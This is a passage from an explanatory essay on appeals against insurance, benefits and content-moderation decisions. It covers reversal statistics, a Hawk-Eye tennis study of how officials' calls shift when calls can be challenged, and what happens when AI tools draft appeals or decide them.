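| HealthCare.gov plans, payment after treatment, 2024 | about 85 million | under 1% | about 34% |

Insurers automate some of this work, but the figures do not separate refusals that a machine made or recommended from the rest.

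The European Commission reports that since the Digital Services Act took effect, online platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) dates these figures to 17 February 2026. In a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the largest platforms' own reports that they wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The higher figure may reflect a rise in the rate over time or a difference in who is counting.

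Appeals can succeed often and still correct few wrong decisions. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, the office corrects 80 refusals and leaves 920 in place. Perfect appeal reviewers would correct only 20 more. Doubling the share of people who appeal would correct 80 more, at the same 80 per cent success rate.

This weakens the case for relying on appeals in place of routine review. In the earlier example of a reviewer who heard only objections, half of the people with a wrong decision contested it. If only 10 per cent did so, and nothing else changed, she would correct 4 errors and introduce 4, with no gain in accuracy. She might still correct more errors than she introduced if the appellants brought good evidence, but she would hear from very few of the people with wrong decisions.

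### Why the reversal rate does not reveal the error rate

The share of appealed refusals that insurers reverse does not show what share of all refusals were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Suppose two offices each refuse 10,000 claims, and the first is wrong about 1,000 of them and the second about 8,000. In both, a tenth of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, 80 per cent of them win, and nobody else appeals. Both offices report a reversal rate of 80 per cent, although the first was wrong about 10 per cent of its refusals and the second about 80 per cent.

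A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret, because the office may have made few mistakes or its appeal reviewers may be upholding decisions without properly checking them. The rate for Medicare Advantage insurers ranged from 51.0 per cent at Kaiser to 95.5 per cent at Centene, but this doesn't show which insurer made better first decisions. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the original request lacked the necessary documents. In that case, the refusal may have been correct given the information the insurer had.

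Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals and won 80.7 per cent of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 9 per cent of all refusals, at least in part. If those reversals were right, at least that share of refusals should not have stood once the insurer had the full facts. The same calculation for HealthCare.gov gives a minimum of about 0.1 per cent, which is almost useless because so few people appeal. To estimate how many uncontested refusals should also have been reversed, someone has to re-examine a random sample of them.

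According to California Insider, American rules have required insurers since January 2026 to give specific reasons when they refuse to approve treatment, and to publish their refusal, appeal and reversal rates on their websites each year. Publishing these rates may help because it lets outsiders ask why one insurer's figures differ so much from another's.

The errors that remain probably fall unevenly. Appealing takes knowledge, time and sometimes money, and the people with the least of these are often those government systems assess most. Mistakes in a person's favour may also survive, because a wrongly paid claimant has no reason to complain. Content moderation is an exception, since someone who reported a post can challenge a platform's decision to leave it up. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 70 per cent of 1,400 such cases about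 alleged hate speech.

### How the prospect of a challenge changes the first decision

People who expect a challenge may decide differently. Some of the clearest evidence comes from professional tennis, where people make the decisions and a machine reviews them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studied Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call, and Hawk-Eye could overturn it in front of the crowd. Because the system had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, the researchers could check officials' first calls in both periods, including calls that nobody challenged. They compared 109 men's singles matches without challenges to 589 with them.

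Once players could challenge, officials called more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. Among balls up to 20 mm inside, the share they wrongly called out fell by about 4.1 points. This fall could be due to chance, but the difference between balls outside and inside the line was statistically significant.

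The probable explanation is that reversing a wrong "out" call causes more trouble than reversing a wrong "in" call. When an official wrongly calls a ball in, the reversal usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Within a match, officials also shifted their calls away from the type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and more strongly after a wrong "out" call.

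Almog and colleagues found no evidence that officials became careless because the machine would catch their mistakes. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, the adjusted error rate of first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower when calls could be challenged, a difference that could be due to chance. The unadjusted figures for these balls, per 100 calls, show what happened to the errors.

| Mistake | Without challenges | First calls, with challenges | Corrected after a challenge | Left uncorrected |
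|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called in, landed out | 5.61 | 6.19 | 2.09 | 4.10 |
| Called out, landed in | 8.28 | 6.27 | 1.35 | 4.92 |

Uncorrected mistakes fell from about 13.9 to 9.0 per 100 calls. Most of that drop came from corrections, and about 1.4 mistakes per 100 calls of it came from officials making fewer mistakes. But challenges corrected only 34 per cent of the wrong "in" calls and 22 per cent of the wrong "out" calls, although players very rarely ran out of challenges. The players were professionals who had a strong motive to object and were on the court when the ball landed.

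A benefits office might see a similar shift. Claimants appeal against refusals but not against payments, so a caseworker who dislikes reversals could start paying more of the doubtful claims. If managers investigate only wrongful payments, this might offset the resulting pressure to refuse claims. Whether the shift would be an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the tennis data, a calculation that ignored the change in officials' behaviour would overstate the value of review if a wrong "in" call were more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call.

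Tennis line calls are only partly comparable to other decisions. A ball lands in one place, cameras can locate it almost exactly, and the official has little relevant information that the cameras lack. An appeal reviewer has no instrument that can establish whether a claimant is honest or a rule is fair. A player can challenge a call within seconds, while a claimant may have to collect documents and wait without an income. When a model makes the first decision, embarrassment at being overruled does not affect it, and successful appeals will not change its later decisions unless someone retrains it or alters its threshold. The tennis result is therefore relevant mainly to caseworkers and their managers.

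The study also compared different tournaments instead of assigning challenges at random. Among only the events observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### When AI writes the appeal

The largest weakness of contestation is that so few people use it, and AI tools could help with this. KFF describes new tools that help patients and doctors appeal against insurers' refusals, and others that predict whether an insurer will pay. A claimant who struggles with official letters could describe her situation to a chatbot and get a clear argument with a list of the documents she needs.

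The same tools also make weak appeals easier to file. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Suppose also that each appeal takes an hour to decide and that reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong refusals appealed.

| | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 100 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 90 (1%) | 2,700 (30%) |
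| Hours needed | 190 | 3,200 |
| Wrong refusals reversed, if the office finds the hours | 80 | 400 |

With the extra staff, the office corrects five times as many mistakes. If it still has only 190 hours, each appeal gets less than four minutes and is as rushed as the review it was supposed to correct. The percentages are invented, but demand for appeals can grow quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, according to RTÉ. The increase may have nothing to do with AI, since the centre opened only in November 2024 and more people will have heard of it.

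Rejecting appeals that look machine-written would hurt the people who most need help with writing. The office could instead ask every appellant to identify the fact or rule in dispute and attach any evidence, which a good tool would help them do. It could also group appeals that make the same argument. If 300 people object to the treatment of redundancy payments, one careful ruling could settle that question for all of them.

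The office might also want a machine to decide the appeals. *Conceptualising Contestability* discusses a proposal for a trusted outside algorithm that would review decisions automatically. Sarra finds nothing in the GDPR's text that clearly forbids an automated decision on an appeal, provided one of the regulation's exceptions applies. If the claimant contested that decision too, a machine could decide again, and this could continue until she asked for a person to decide. Sarra doubts that full automation would be legitimate, because an appeal depends on the details of one person's situation, which statistical generalisations handle badly.
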